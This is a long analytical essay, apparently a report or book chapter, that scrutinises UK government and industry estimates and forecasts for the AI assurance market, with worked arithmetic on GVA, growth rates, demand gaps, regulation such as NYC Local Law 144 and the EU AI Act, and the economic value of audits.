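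The five-digit estimate of assurance staff is also less precise than it looks. DSIT puts London's share of suppliers anywhere from 47% to 69%, and Scotland's from 5% to 11%. With that much uncertainty about where firms are located, the staff count is unlikely to be accurate to the nearest person. "Roughly 10,000 or fewer" would be a safer description.

### From 17 specialists to 84

DSIT says the number of specialised assurance companies rose from 17 to 84 in two years, and concludes that this part of the market has grown significantly. The two numbers come from studies by different teams. The 2023 sector study found 17 in its dataset of 3,170 AI companies, and Frontier's study found 84.

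The definitions differ too. The sector study counted a company as "dedicated" only if it earned most of its money from its own AI service, product, platform or hardware. The software also gave each company one main capability, so a firm that built machine-learning tools and sold bias audits could end up under machine learning. Frontier set a lower bar, requiring only that assurance be part of a company's core offering. One of the 17 was Smarter Human, which helps companies use AI ethically and legally. A consultancy that offered the same help without its own technology might have qualified for Frontier's list but not the sector study's.

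Real growth is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The 17 companies had total revenue of just over £34 million, an average of £2 million each. New companies usually start small, so many new ones should have lowered the average. Instead, the 84 companies average £4.3 million of GVA, more than twice the average revenue of the 17. If the 84 had the same ratio of GVA to revenue as large AI companies, their total revenue would be nearly 18 times that of the 17.

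Company registrations support the same conclusion. An average of 269 AI companies a year registered in Britain between 2011 and 2021. At that rate, one in eight new AI companies would have had to go into assurance to produce 67 new specialists in two years, unless many older firms had switched. There was probably some growth, since DSIT reports that 80% of the specialised firms show "growth signals", though it doesn't explain what those are. A proper test would check when each of the 84 firms registered at Companies House and how many were already selling assurance in 2022.

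### 161 firms or 524

The 2025 roadmap's foreword, by the minister, cites "over 524 companies operating in the market", while its introduction cites an estimated 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The introduction attributes the 161 figure to the November 2024 analysis, but DSIT's main report doesn't contain it, and no combination of the four groups adds up to it.

The wording suggests that 161 suppliers have headquarters in Britain and 524 do business there. If so, 69% are foreign, a high share compared with the 2023 sector study, in which only 10% of companies had headquarters abroad, though 52% of the AI security providers in Perspective Economics' count did. The consultants may instead have identified 161 firms individually and estimated the rest. The roadmap doesn't explain the difference, so a writer who needs one number should use 524, describe it as suppliers active in Britain, and give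 the breakdown. The £1.01 billion of GVA covers all 524, so dividing it by 161 would overstate the GVA per firm.

### Bigger than America, for its size

DSIT also says that Britain's AI assurance market is larger relative to its economic activity than those of the US, Germany and France. In a footnote, it defines economic activity as total GDP in 2023. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, so an American sector of £7 billion would count as smaller than Britain's £1 billion by this measure.

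The main report gives no figures for the other three countries, and the ranking depends on how well the consultants could find firms there. "AI assurance" is largely a British term. DSIT notes that the American standards agency, NIST, uses "AI risk management", and many German and French firms describe their work in their own languages. If Frontier searched for the same English phrases in every country, it would have found a larger share of Britain's suppliers than of other countries'. The ranking would also be easier to trust if it used the size of each country's AI sector as the denominator, because a country with more AI has more to test.

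The claim has become broader as others have repeated it. DSIT names three countries, but Frontier's own summary says that Britain surpasses "other countries", qualified only by the adjustment for the size of the economy. No published figure supports a claim that Britain leads the world.

### What interviews add

Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people from government and industry between August and October 2025 about assurance in defence, national security and policing. Fifteen interviews can't establish the size of the market, and the paper repeats the £1.01 billion figure. The interviews do reveal work that someone searching company websites would miss or misread.

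Much of that work is in-house. Security organisations adopted AI before there were many outside testers to hire, so they built their own teams. One intelligence organisation now uses outside tools only for certain specialist tasks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has also made Bailo, its software for tracking models and their documentation, free for anyone to use. A measure based on sales would count neither the in-house work nor Bailo. Some interviewees preferred in-house checks because they avoid the slow vetting of new suppliers. One described existing internal processes as "free resources", although the staff who run them are paid.

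The interviews also show that one job can pass through several organisations. The police outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which subcontracted part of the work to a private company. Using GVA avoids counting the subcontractor's fee twice, but an estimator who classed the laboratory as a research organisation and excluded it would count only the subcontractor's part.

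Buyers also disagree about what they are buying. An academic told the researchers that assurance means "different things to different people", from narrow technical tests to compliance processes and broader definitions. Some police organisations keep using the same few vetted companies because they can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so a long list of suppliers doesn't mean that a police buyer has much choice.

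A survey of the 524 suppliers could fill the largest gap in the British estimate. It could ask how many staff work on AI assurance, what share of their time it takes, and how much of the work is for outside customers. DSIT's existing survey covered 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and is most useful for learning about demand. Even 250 replies from suppliers, the number the AI sector study obtained, would cover nearly half the list. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* collection now runs to 2025, so researchers could also compare the answers with a recent official total.

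## Forecasting the market, and testing the forecast

The British government has published two forecasts for 2035, £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion, and compares both with Frontier's figure of £1.01 billion for 2024. An investment firm in San Francisco expects a world market of $276 billion by 2030. Forecasters can reach such figures by extending a past trend, taking a share of a larger total, or estimating what buyers will spend.

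### Extending a trend

The £6.53 billion is a trend forecast. Frontier Economics estimates that the sector's GVA could reach that level by 2035 if it keeps growing about as fast as it did over the previous five years. Frontier's public summary doesn't give the rate, but the start and end figures imply one. There are eleven years from 2024 to 2035, so the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that connects the two figures, is:

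(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 = 18.5%

If the £1.01 billion really describes 2023, as the dates of company accounts suggest, the rate falls to 16.8%.

Small differences in the growth rate have large effects over eleven years. Growth of 13.5% a year would produce £4.1 billion in 2035, and growth of 23.5% would produce £10.3 billion. An error of five percentage points would be easy to make in a sector this new. If the sector had also grown at 18.5% a year before 2024, it would have been worth about £430 million in 2019. Three years later, the government's first count of specialist assurance companies found 17. If Frontier estimated past growth from the old accounts of firms on its 2024 list, the rate is probably too high, because that list leaves out firms that had already closed.

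The rate may also be too low. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product" because demand for it rises as people use more AI, and the AI sector has grown much faster than 18.5% a year. According to the UK government's sector studies, the sector's jobs grew by 31% a year between 2022 and 2024, while its revenue grew by 34% in the first year and 68% in the second.

Neither DSIT's main report nor Frontier's summary specifies whether the £6.53 billion is in 2024 or 2035 prices. If it is in 2035 prices and inflation averages 2%, it is worth about £5.3 billion in 2024 prices.

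### With action or without it

Frontier expects the sector to reach £6.53 billion "even if many of the current market barriers persist", so this is a forecast of what happens if policy does little to remove them. DSIT's report repeats this condition in its main text, but its executive summary makes the same figure depend on the country taking its opportunities for growth. In the foreword, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote that the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken". This is consistent with Frontier's condition, since action might push the market above the trend, but few readers would guess that Frontier expects the market to reach £6.53 billion without such action.

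The UK government's announcement, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, went further than Frontier, describing the market as "set to grow six-fold" and presenting new government support as part of the reason. Even on Frontier's figures, the increase is £5.5 billion, because the market is already worth £1 billion. On the same day, techUK (2024) told its members that the market could pass £6.5 billion if the country addressed market barriers, which reverses Frontier's condition.

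The condition matters for judging the policy, because a policy's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If the sector would reach £6.53 billion without the policy, the government can take credit only for growth beyond that, and in 2024 it didn't publish a figure for such growth.

### Where the £18.8 billion comes from

The larger forecast appeared in September 2025, when the UK government wrote in the foreword to its roadmap that the market could reach "over £18.8 billion GVA by 2035" if the country addressed barriers to widespread AI adoption. A ministerial statement of the same date, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), gives the figure as a maximum instead of a minimum, with the wording "as much as £18.8 billion".

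Reaching £18.8 billion from £1.01 billion would take growth of 30.5% a year. The foreword doesn't give a source or method for the £18.8 billion, and the figure doesn't appear in DSIT's main 2024 report or in Frontier's summary. The roadmap lists an economic analysis of the assurance market among its research, so the figure most likely comes from a high-growth scenario in Frontier's full study, which DSIT published as an annex. This is a guess. Karner and colleagues repeat the figure but cite only the roadmap, so their paper isn't separate evidence for it.

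Frontier's forecast also depends on what happens to barriers in the assurance market, such as buyers' difficulty in judging quality, while the roadmap's depends on what happens to barriers to using AI at all. The £12.3 billion difference between the two British forecasts is therefore not an estimate of what the government's assurance measures would add. The largest sum the roadmap commits to those measures is an £11 million innovation fund.

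Reaching £18.8 billion of GVA would take 234,000 workers at Frontier's figure of £80,300 per worker. At the AI sector's 2024 average of about £137,000 per worker, it would still take 137,000 workers, more than the 86,139 people the whole sector employed. Cyber security, which ministers often compare with AI assurance, contributed nearly £4 billion in 2019 with 43,000 full-time workers, according to the UK government. AI assurance would have to contribute almost five times as much as cyber security did that year.

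The assurance market could still reach £18.8 billion. It would have to grow at about the same rate as AI jobs have recently. But if AI jobs also kept growing at that rate for eleven more years, Britain would have about 1.7 million of them, twenty times as many as in 2024, and anyone who cites the £18.8 billion forecast should be willing to defend that figure too.

### Taking a share of a larger total

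Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, estimate what Britain could earn by taking a share of a world total. Their paper, which the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, helped publish, starts from a forecast that the world market for "AI assurance technologies" will reach $276 billion in 2030. They then apply Britain's share of the cyber security market in 2022:

$276 billion × 8.5% = $23.5 billion, or about £18 billion a year

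The $276 billion forecast comes from Juniper Ventures, which put the market at $1.6 billion in 2023. To reach $276 billion, the market would have to grow 109% a year for seven years. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways refer to Juniper's "modelling" but don't describe it, so their readers can't tell which assumptions produce the growth.

Juniper has a financial interest in the forecast, because a large market helps persuade investors to join its funds. It is an early-stage investment firm that invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a Norwegian certification company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024, the same year that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cited its forecast. The academic paper *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) nevertheless cites the forecast as an "independent market study".

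Juniper's definition is very broad. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who adopt it, count bias tests and compliance audits, but also alignment research, tamper-proof cases for computer chips, firewalls, content moderation and software that spots copied images. They also count "defensive AI", which protects businesses from cyberattacks and accounts for most of Gartner's $51.3 billion. Many of the products don't exist yet. The second fund's first three investments are similarly broad. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, which is assurance in the ordinary sense, while Alien Labs verifies the identity of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs builds private AI systems for organisations with sensitive data.

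Even with a definition that broad, Juniper's starting figure is inconsistent with the British one. Frontier's £1.01 billion is about $1.3 billion, or four-fifths of Juniper's world market in 2023, even though it measures GVA, which is normally well below revenue. Frontier's trend would take Britain to £2.8 billion by 2030, so if both forecasts described the same market, Britain's share would fall from four-fifths to about 1.3% of Juniper's total.

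The end figure is just as hard to fit with forecasts for AI as a whole, because it exceeds the $226 billion that Forrester's numbers imply for all AI software in 2030. IDC (2024), another market-research company, expected AI software spending to grow by 33.9% a year to 2028. If that rate lasted from 2023 to 2030 while assurance grew by 109% a year, assurance would become 22 times as large relative to AI software.

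The second step, the 8.5% share, also has problems. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways take British cyber security revenue and the size of the world market from separate pages on Statista, a statistics website, so the two figures may not cover the same products. Success in an established industry also doesn't guarantee the same share of a new one. They accept that the return is hard to predict and suggest that Britain could win a much higher share. Each percentage point is worth $2.8 billion a year on Juniper's total, so the guess about the share matters far less than the total does.

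They correctly describe the £18 billion as companies' annual revenue, but the Social Market Foundation's press release, *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*, describes it as money "for the UK economy". Large British AI companies produced 60p of GVA per £1 of revenue in 2022. At that rate, £18 billion of revenue would add £10.8 billion to the economy. At the medium-sized companies' rate of 20p, it would add only £3.6 billion. The £18 billion is also revenue in 2030, while the government's £18.8 billion is GVA in 2035. Nothing published connects the two figures, so their similarity is not evidence for the government's forecast.

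### Building up from buyers

A forecaster can also start with the customers. Suppose a bank spends £10 million a year on AI, uses 6% of that to check the systems, and pays a third of the checking budget to outside firms. Those firms earn £200,000 a year from the bank. Adding up the same calculation for every buyer gives the size of the market, and readers can dispute each of the three assumptions separately.

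The share of AI spending that goes to checking is the hardest figure to find. Forrester expects governance software to make up 7% of AI software spending in 2030. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* compares that $8 billion with almost $400 billion of enterprise spending on AI systems, which gives 2%. Gartner forecasts that spending in 2030 will be $16.4 billion on securing AI and $1.21 trillion on AI software, which gives 1.4%. These ratios indicate only a rough range, because all three include products that control or protect AI systems without assessing them, and Forrester's and Gartner's leave out audits.

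The table applies a similar range of percentages to the three totals for 2030.

| Share of AI spending that goes on assurance | Total of $226 billion (implied by Forrester) | Total of $400 billion (ISE Magazine) | Total of $1.21 trillion (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.3 billion | $4.0 billion | $12.1 billion |
| 2% | $4.5 billion | $8.0 billion | $24.2 billion |
| 5% | $11.3 billion | $20.0 billion | $60.5 billion |
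| 7% | $15.8 billion | $28.0 billion | $84.7 billion |
| Share needed to reach $276 billion | 122% | 69% | 23% |

The results range from $2.3 billion to $84.7 billion, and the choice of total matters almost as much as the choice of percentage. If the percentage includes in-house work, sales will be lower than these results. In the earlier example of the ten banks, outside testers did a third of the work by value, which would cut $28 billion to about $9 billion. Juniper's forecast is higher than every result in the table. Even with Gartner's total, the largest, buyers would have to spend almost a quarter as much on assurance as on AI software to reach it.

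The same arithmetic can test the British starting figure. At 60p of GVA per £1 of revenue, Frontier's £1.01 billion of GVA implies revenue of about £1.7 billion, or 12% of the AI sector's £14.2 billion in 2023. That share is well above any of the three ratios, which would be expected if the count includes developers' in-house testing.

The total needs as much scrutiny as the percentage. DSIT supports its case for growth with an American prediction that the UK's AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035. That is two and a half times ISE Magazine's figure for enterprise spending in 2030, so the two figures must measure very different things. Applying a ratio based on one to the other would give a meaningless answer.

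### Britain's demand gap

DSIT estimates the gap between suppliers' current turnover and what customers might spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The range measures spending rather than GVA, and it applies to the market at the time of the study, not in 2035.

The sector's size is measured in GVA and the gap in spending, so the two shouldn't be added directly, even though the sector's size plus the top of the gap comes to £6.06 billion, close to the £6.53 billion forecast. Again assuming 60p of GVA per £1 of turnover, the sector's £1.01 billion of GVA converts to about £1.7 billion of turnover. Adding the gap to that puts possible spending between £2.8 billion and £6.7 billion. In GVA terms, closing the gap would add between £0.65 billion and £3.0 billion if British suppliers won all the work.

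Sales figures can't show a gap like this, because nobody has placed the orders. Frontier drew on interviews with people in the market, who suggested that supply lagged behind possible demand, and on economic theory about why a worthwhile purchase might not happen. It lists four barriers. One is what economists call information asymmetry. For example, a bank might pay £100,000 for a test of its lending model if it could tell a good tester from a bad one. Another is that some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the test, such as borrowers who get fairer decisions. The other two are uncertainty about the AI market and the difficulty of getting many companies to act together.

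Many potential customers also don't know what they could buy. In DSIT's survey of business leaders, 62% were familiar with bias audits but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so some unmet demand is plausible. But what people might spend if they knew more is much less certain than what they have budgeted, and the top of DSIT's range is nearly five times the bottom. The gap is a reason to look for customers, but forecasters can't derive a growth rate from it.

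### What makes buyers buy

Most customers currently buy assurance to protect their reputations, according to Frontier's analysis for DSIT. A company can postpone this purchase in a bad year. Legal duties should produce steadier demand, and Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect them to drive the market the way emissions standards drove investment in climate technology. Outside auditors' gains depend on whether the law requires companies to use them and is enforced.

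The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, but most can do the assessment themselves. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI inside products that already require it, such as medical devices. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways count Article 55 of the Act as an existing source of demand. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks, though developers can do much of that work with their own staff.

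The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products. A 2024 forecast that assumed a rush of European customers in 2026 needs redoing with the dates in the current text of the Act.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms to undergo audits, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains. Those audits cover compliance with the whole Act, so only part of the fee pays for examining AI.

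New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to what an assurance firm would want. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio like the one in the Upstart case, using the most-selected group as the comparison. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates about the tool.

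Few employers seem to have bought an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits linked to the law that appeared in its first six months.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and an outsider looking at a website can't distinguish a company with no covered software from one that is ignoring its duty. The distinction matters less for a market forecast, because neither company pays an auditor. A forecast that multiplied the price of an audit by all 391 employers would have been about 22 times too high, assuming that employers who bought audits posted them.

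Weak enforcement probably explains part of the shortfall. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes, and rise for later ones. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered the law's first two years, and the city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would gain if employers took the warning seriously. Stricter enforcement could raise demand considerably without any change to the law.

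Illinois's SB 315 imposes a stricter duty on far fewer companies. It requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives rough prices for audits of such companies: $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited one, $1 million or more for a deeper one, and several million dollars a year for the most thorough. If the law covered ten developers, limited audits would bring in $3 million to $6 million a year. Audits at $5 million each would bring in $50 million, less than a fifth of what Gartner expects companies to spend on AI governance platforms in 2026. Such audits may matter a great deal for safety, but they can't produce a market worth billions. Even at $5 million each, it would take about 55,000 audits a year to reach Juniper's $276 billion.

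Foreign laws can create work for British firms. DSIT cites a study by a group of UK regulators that found more British customers were looking to the EU Act and the New York law when they sought assurance. Britain's own plans are a weaker basis for a forecast. In November 2024 DSIT repeated the government's intention to place binding requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models, yet two years later the AI Security Institute still couldn't compel them to hand over a model for testing. A forecaster should count laws in force separately from laws a government has only promised.

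### Comparing forecasts with 2026

Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Each one's starting figure and growth rate imply a value for 2026, which can be compared with estimates that other firms published that year.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Implied value for 2026 | Estimates for 2026 published that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures, AI assurance technologies | 109% | $14.5 billion | Gartner, securing AI: $2.8 billion |
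| Forrester, AI governance software | 30% | $5.5 billion | Gartner, AI governance: $492 million |
| MarketsandMarkets, AI governance | 45% | $1.9 billion | Global Market Insights: $1.1 billion; Gartner: $492 million |

All three are well above the newer estimates. The comparison is imperfect because the definitions differ, and because publishers may revise their 2026 estimates once companies have reported their sales. MarketsandMarkets includes privacy tools, which could explain part of why its figure is higher than Global Market Insights' figure. The gap between Juniper and Gartner is harder to explain by definitions. Juniper's covers much more, but sales of the extra products would have to be $11.7 billion a year by now, and many of those products were still at the research stage in 2024.

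The growth required to reach $276 billion by 2030 is another check on that forecast. A market starting from Gartner's $2.8 billion would have to more than triple every year to reach that figure. Gartner expects growth of 68.7% in 2027 and about 61% in 2028, which would take spending on securing AI to almost $7.7 billion. ISE Magazine reports a similar figure, $8 billion, for AI systems security in 2030, so even forecasts for similar products can differ by two years on when spending will reach about the same level.

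A forecast that passes these comparisons should also include its growth rate, price basis, the laws it assumes, and the number of workers or purchases it would require. A forecaster who can't supply these details should call the figure a scenario.

Testing the British forecasts would require a new count of suppliers, using Frontier's definition and method. The trend behind the £6.53 billion forecast implies £1.4 billion of GVA in 2026, and the growth behind the £18.8 billion forecast implies £1.7 billion. A count made now probably couldn't tell them apart. The £0.3 billion difference is half of the roughly £0.6 billion that Frontier's totals leave for AI developers, and much of that is probably from testing their own systems. By 2030 the two paths would be at £2.8 billion and £5.0 billion, far enough apart for a careful survey to show which was closer.

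## Working out what assurance adds to the economy

Frontier Economics describes its £1.01 billion estimate as the "current contribution" of AI assurance to the British economy. The figure is the sector's gross value added (GVA). To get the net contribution, an economist would subtract what the suppliers' staff would have produced in other jobs, add any benefits to clients and the public that the fees don't cover, and subtract any harm.

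### One audit, followed through the accounts

Suppose a bank pays £1 million for an outside audit of a lending model that it wouldn't otherwise have checked. The auditor buys £400,000 of computing power and advice from other British firms, so its GVA rises by £600,000 and theirs by £400,000. The audit is a cost that hasn't yet earned the bank anything, so the bank's GVA falls by £1 million and total GVA doesn't change.

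The audit also takes people away from other work. Officials who appraise government spending use HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which tells them to assume "full displacement of jobs". Under this assumption, a worker who leaves a different job fills every new one. If the auditor's staff and suppliers would have produced £1 million elsewhere, the accounts look like this:

| Who | Change in GVA |
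|---|---|
| The bank | −£1.0 million |
| The auditor | +£0.6 million |
| The auditor's suppliers | +£0.4 million |
| Firms that lost the staff and other resources | −£1.0 million |
| Total before any benefit from the audit | −£1.0 million |

The audit therefore has to produce £1 million of benefits before the country breaks even. It could do so by preventing losses. If there is a 5% chance that the model has a fault that would cost £40 million, and the audit would catch such a fault half the time, the expected saving is:

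0.05 × 0.5 × £40 million = £1 million

Some of the bank's losses don't count as losses to the country because they are another party's gains. HM Treasury classes fines as transfers, so avoiding a £10 million fine saves the bank £10 million but costs the government the same amount. The harm that led to the fine does count. If a scandal drives borrowers to a rival bank, the rival gains much of what the first bank loses. Since most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputations, they may be willing to pay much more than the country gains.

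The audit could also speed up adoption. Suppose the model would save the bank £4 million a year, and without an audit the bank would wait two years before using it. The Green Book discounts next year's benefits by 3.5%, so the two extra years of use are worth £7.9 million. Subtracting the £1 million cost leaves £6.9 million. But if the bank would have used the model just as soon without an audit, the adoption gain is zero.

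The analyst can't be sure which is true, but can work out how likely the audit has to be to change the bank's decision. The Green Book calls this kind of break-even figure a switching value:

£1 million ÷ £7.9 million = 13%

So the audit is worth buying on these grounds alone if it has at least a 13% chance of bringing the model into use two years earlier. It is often easier to judge whether this switching value of 13% is plausible than to guess the exact probability, though a switching value doesn't prove that the benefit exists.

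Exports are the third possibility. If a bank in Frankfurt pays the £1 million, the money comes from abroad, and Britain gains that amount minus the value of what the auditor's staff and suppliers would have produced in other work. If they would have produced £900,000, the gain is £100,000.

### From one audit to the whole sector

HM Treasury tells officials to compare each proposal with a counterfactual, "business as usual", which is what they expect to happen if nothing changes. In the 2026 edition of the Green Book, "displacement" on its own refers only to improvements in one place that are offset by worse outcomes nearby. The 2018 edition, quoted in Designing Buildings' *Economic displacement*, used the word for any increase in economic activity offset by reductions elsewhere. The older definition is more useful for assurance, where activity moves between industries more than between towns.

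Several other rules in the Green Book apply to claims about assurance. Officials shouldn't use changes in GDP or GVA to choose between options. They should generally assume that government purchases from a particular industry have no effect on national labour productivity. They also can't count the extra spending by newly hired workers, because almost any public spending has that effect. To claim that a proposal raises employment, officials need compelling evidence and the approval of their organisation's chief economist.

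These rules apply to public spending, but the reasoning behind them works for Frontier's estimate too. The 12,572 workers in that estimate produce about £80,300 each. Assume that clients get exactly what they pay for, and that each worker would otherwise have had a job producing £60,000. The net gain is then:

12,572 × (£80,300 − £60,000) = £255 million

That is a quarter of the headline figure. But many of these people could have worked elsewhere in the AI sector, which produced about £90,000 per worker in 2023. On that comparison, the country loses £122 million. Both results are rough, partly because average output per worker is a poor guide to what one more worker would produce. But they show that even an accurate GVA figure is weak evidence of the sector's net value. Most of the case for assurance must rest on benefits outside the sector, and the British government puts most weight on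 faster adoption of AI.

### What surveys can establish about adoption

A release from the Social Market Foundation summarizes the argument: "Assurance leads to trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption leads to innovation." Each step can fail. A company may not believe the auditor, or it may trust a system and still have no use for it. It may also adopt a system it doesn't much trust, because the system is cheap or competitors have one.

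In DSIT's survey of business leaders, only 44% said they were comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing British regulations. Many blamed a limited understanding of assurance. When asked what made the terminology hard to use, 31% mentioned the lack of international standardisation and 26% mentioned limited understanding within their own organisation. Nearly all respondents knew about risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 37% had heard of model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs.

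These answers suggest that many companies would benefit from clearer guidance. They don't show that assurance increases adoption, because the published results don't compare AI use at companies that bought assurance with use at companies that didn't. Respondents who felt uncomfortable about proving compliance may already have been using many AI systems.

A better survey would ask companies that don't use AI to rank a lack of assurance against other reasons, such as cost, a shortage of skills or having no use for it. It would still rely on the reasons managers give, and a manager risks nothing by saying that the company is waiting for better assurance. "We are concerned about safety" may also sound better than "we haven't looked into it". HM Treasury warns that people's answers about what they would pay for something are often biased or inconsistent, and accepts such answers only when good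 evidence from actual behaviour isn't available.

Surveys of trust have the same weakness. According to the Engineering Council, BCS, the professional body for IT, found that 75% of respondents would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code of conduct. Few people would say that accountability made them trust someone less. BCS, which registers IT professionals and would benefit from wider registration, also used the results to argue for making it compulsory in public sector technology jobs.

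The 35 members of the public in DSIT's focus groups didn't always want to know how assurance worked. They looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a recommendation or a certification mark, and wanted more detail only for high-risk uses. A mark could therefore influence people who never read the audit behind it, which helps if the audit was good but makes a bad audit more dangerous.

### Better tests of the adoption claim

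A researcher could offer people a choice of AI products and randomly decide which ones carry a certificate. Because the assignment is random, any difference in take-up comes from the certificate. Participants should have something at stake, such as real money or a worse result if they choose badly. The researcher should also put the certificate on some poor products. If people choose those just as readily, the certificate increases adoption without helping anyone tell good systems from bad ones.

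Experiments like this measure how individuals choose products, while a bank's risk committee may take months over a decision and employ people who can read the audit. For companies, the closest evidence comes from older certificates, such as ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, and Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for basic computer security. Simply comparing certified and uncertified companies isn't enough to show the effect of either certificate, because a well-run company is more likely to get one and would probably have grown faster or made fewer insurance claims anyway.

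Researchers can reduce this problem by tracking companies before and after certification and comparing them with similar companies that were certified later. They can also study companies that needed the certificate to bid for a contract, since their reason for getting it had little to do with how careful they were. Fewer insurance claims after certification would support the argument that assurance prevents losses, but wouldn't show that it speeds up adoption. Testing that requires data on when companies started using the technology.

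Insurance could produce evidence for AI as well, because an insurer that charges audited companies less risks its own money on the audit. *Where are we now with AI assurance*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, reported in February 2025 that insurers did not yet require AI assurance. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reported that insurers were taking assurance into account when deciding on cover, and that investors were requiring it in their checks on companies. techUK gave no figures for either. Data on premiums and claims from before and after audits would be much more persuasive than another opinion survey.

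Certification can also slow adoption. The UK government's roadmap cites a 2021 Qualtrics survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that approval took an average of six months to a year, and that many firms decided against it because of the cost. If the bank in the earlier example were ready to use its model straight away, a six-month wait for a certificate would cost it £2 million in lost savings, twice the auditor's fee.

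Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* models an increase in trust that offsets some of the costs of regulation, but calls the finding indicative. Until there is better evidence, estimates of the value of assurance should show the adoption benefit on a separate line, with its switching value, so that readers can exclude the benefit.

### Why the market might undersupply assurance

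The four market barriers that Frontier lists could all mean that companies buy too little assurance, but they have different effects on its value.

Information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about quality than the buyer, can stop worthwhile audits from being sold. For example, a good audit might cost £100,000 to carry out and be worth £150,000 to a bank, while a bad one costs £20,000 and is worth nothing. If half the auditors are bad and the bank can't tell which, an audit is worth £75,000 to it on average, so it won't pay the £100,000 that a good auditor needs. Good auditors then leave the market. Once the bank realises this, it stops buying, and the £50,000 gain from each good audit is lost. A reliable sign of quality would restore that gain. An auditor's revenue isn't evidence of good work, because some buyers will have paid for bad audits without knowing it.

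A positive externality is a benefit to someone who isn't paying for it. If an audit costs £100,000 and is worth £80,000 to the bank and £50,000 to its borrowers, the bank won't buy it, although society would be £30,000 better off if it did. Such benefits are the strongest argument for a subsidy or a legal duty. They also mean that the fee, and so the sector's GVA, can understate the value of audits that do take place. For example, the published results of a foundation model test may help hundreds of companies without their paying for it.

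Uncertainty affects how long an audit stays useful. Suppose a £100,000 audit is worth £60,000 a year for three years if the rules don't change, but only £60,000 in total if they change after the first year. With a 75% chance of a change, the expected value is:

0.25 × £180,000 + 0.75 × £60,000 = £90,000

The company is right to wait. DSIT's economic analysis found this kind of uncertainty over how Britain would apply its rules and how they would fit with the EU's AI Act. Of the firms it surveyed, 43% said they had a limited understanding of the approaches in Britain and abroad. Waiting because the future is unclear isn't necessarily a market failure, and a subsidy would only encourage companies to buy audits they might soon have to repeat. If the government is the source of the uncertainty, it can do more by settling the rules than by subsidising audits.

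Coordination failure means that companies would all gain from acting together, but none wants to go first. For example, ten banks might buy the same chatbot and each pay £100,000 to test it because there is no agreed format for sharing results. One shared test costing £150,000 would save the banks £850,000 in total, but it would also cut the assurance sector's revenue from £1 million to £150,000. The people who would have done the other nine tests could do something more useful, so the economy would gain while the sector shrank. A government that judged its policy by the size of the sector would count this improvement as a failure. techUK says reusable assurance evidence would similarly cut costs and duplication for buyers and suppliers in energy, water and transport.

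The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has studied demand for outside assurance, likewise argues that this demand does not reflect its value. It adds that assurers often can't get access to the systems and documents they need. Better access would make each audit more valuable even if companies bought no more audits.

### When assurance does harm

All of these examples assume that a good audit is good. A bad one can leave the economy worse off than having no audit, because people act on it. Suppose that many banks are considering models like the one above, and that a quarter of the models are faulty and would each cause £20 million of harm. Without an audit, every bank waits two years and finds any fault in the meantime. An honest £1 million audit stops the faulty models and lets the rest go ahead. The average gain per bank is:

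0.75 × £7.9 million − £1 million = £4.9 million

An auditor that approves everything produces more adoption and less value:

0.75 × £7.9 million − 0.25 × £20 million − £1 million = −£0.1 million

All the banks now use their models, so a study that measured only adoption would rate the bad auditor above the good one.

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason to approve too much. A strict auditor may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later defaulted. Repeat business and the risk of being sued give auditors a reason to be strict, but only if clients or the public eventually find out that an audit was wrong, which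 could take years with a lending model.
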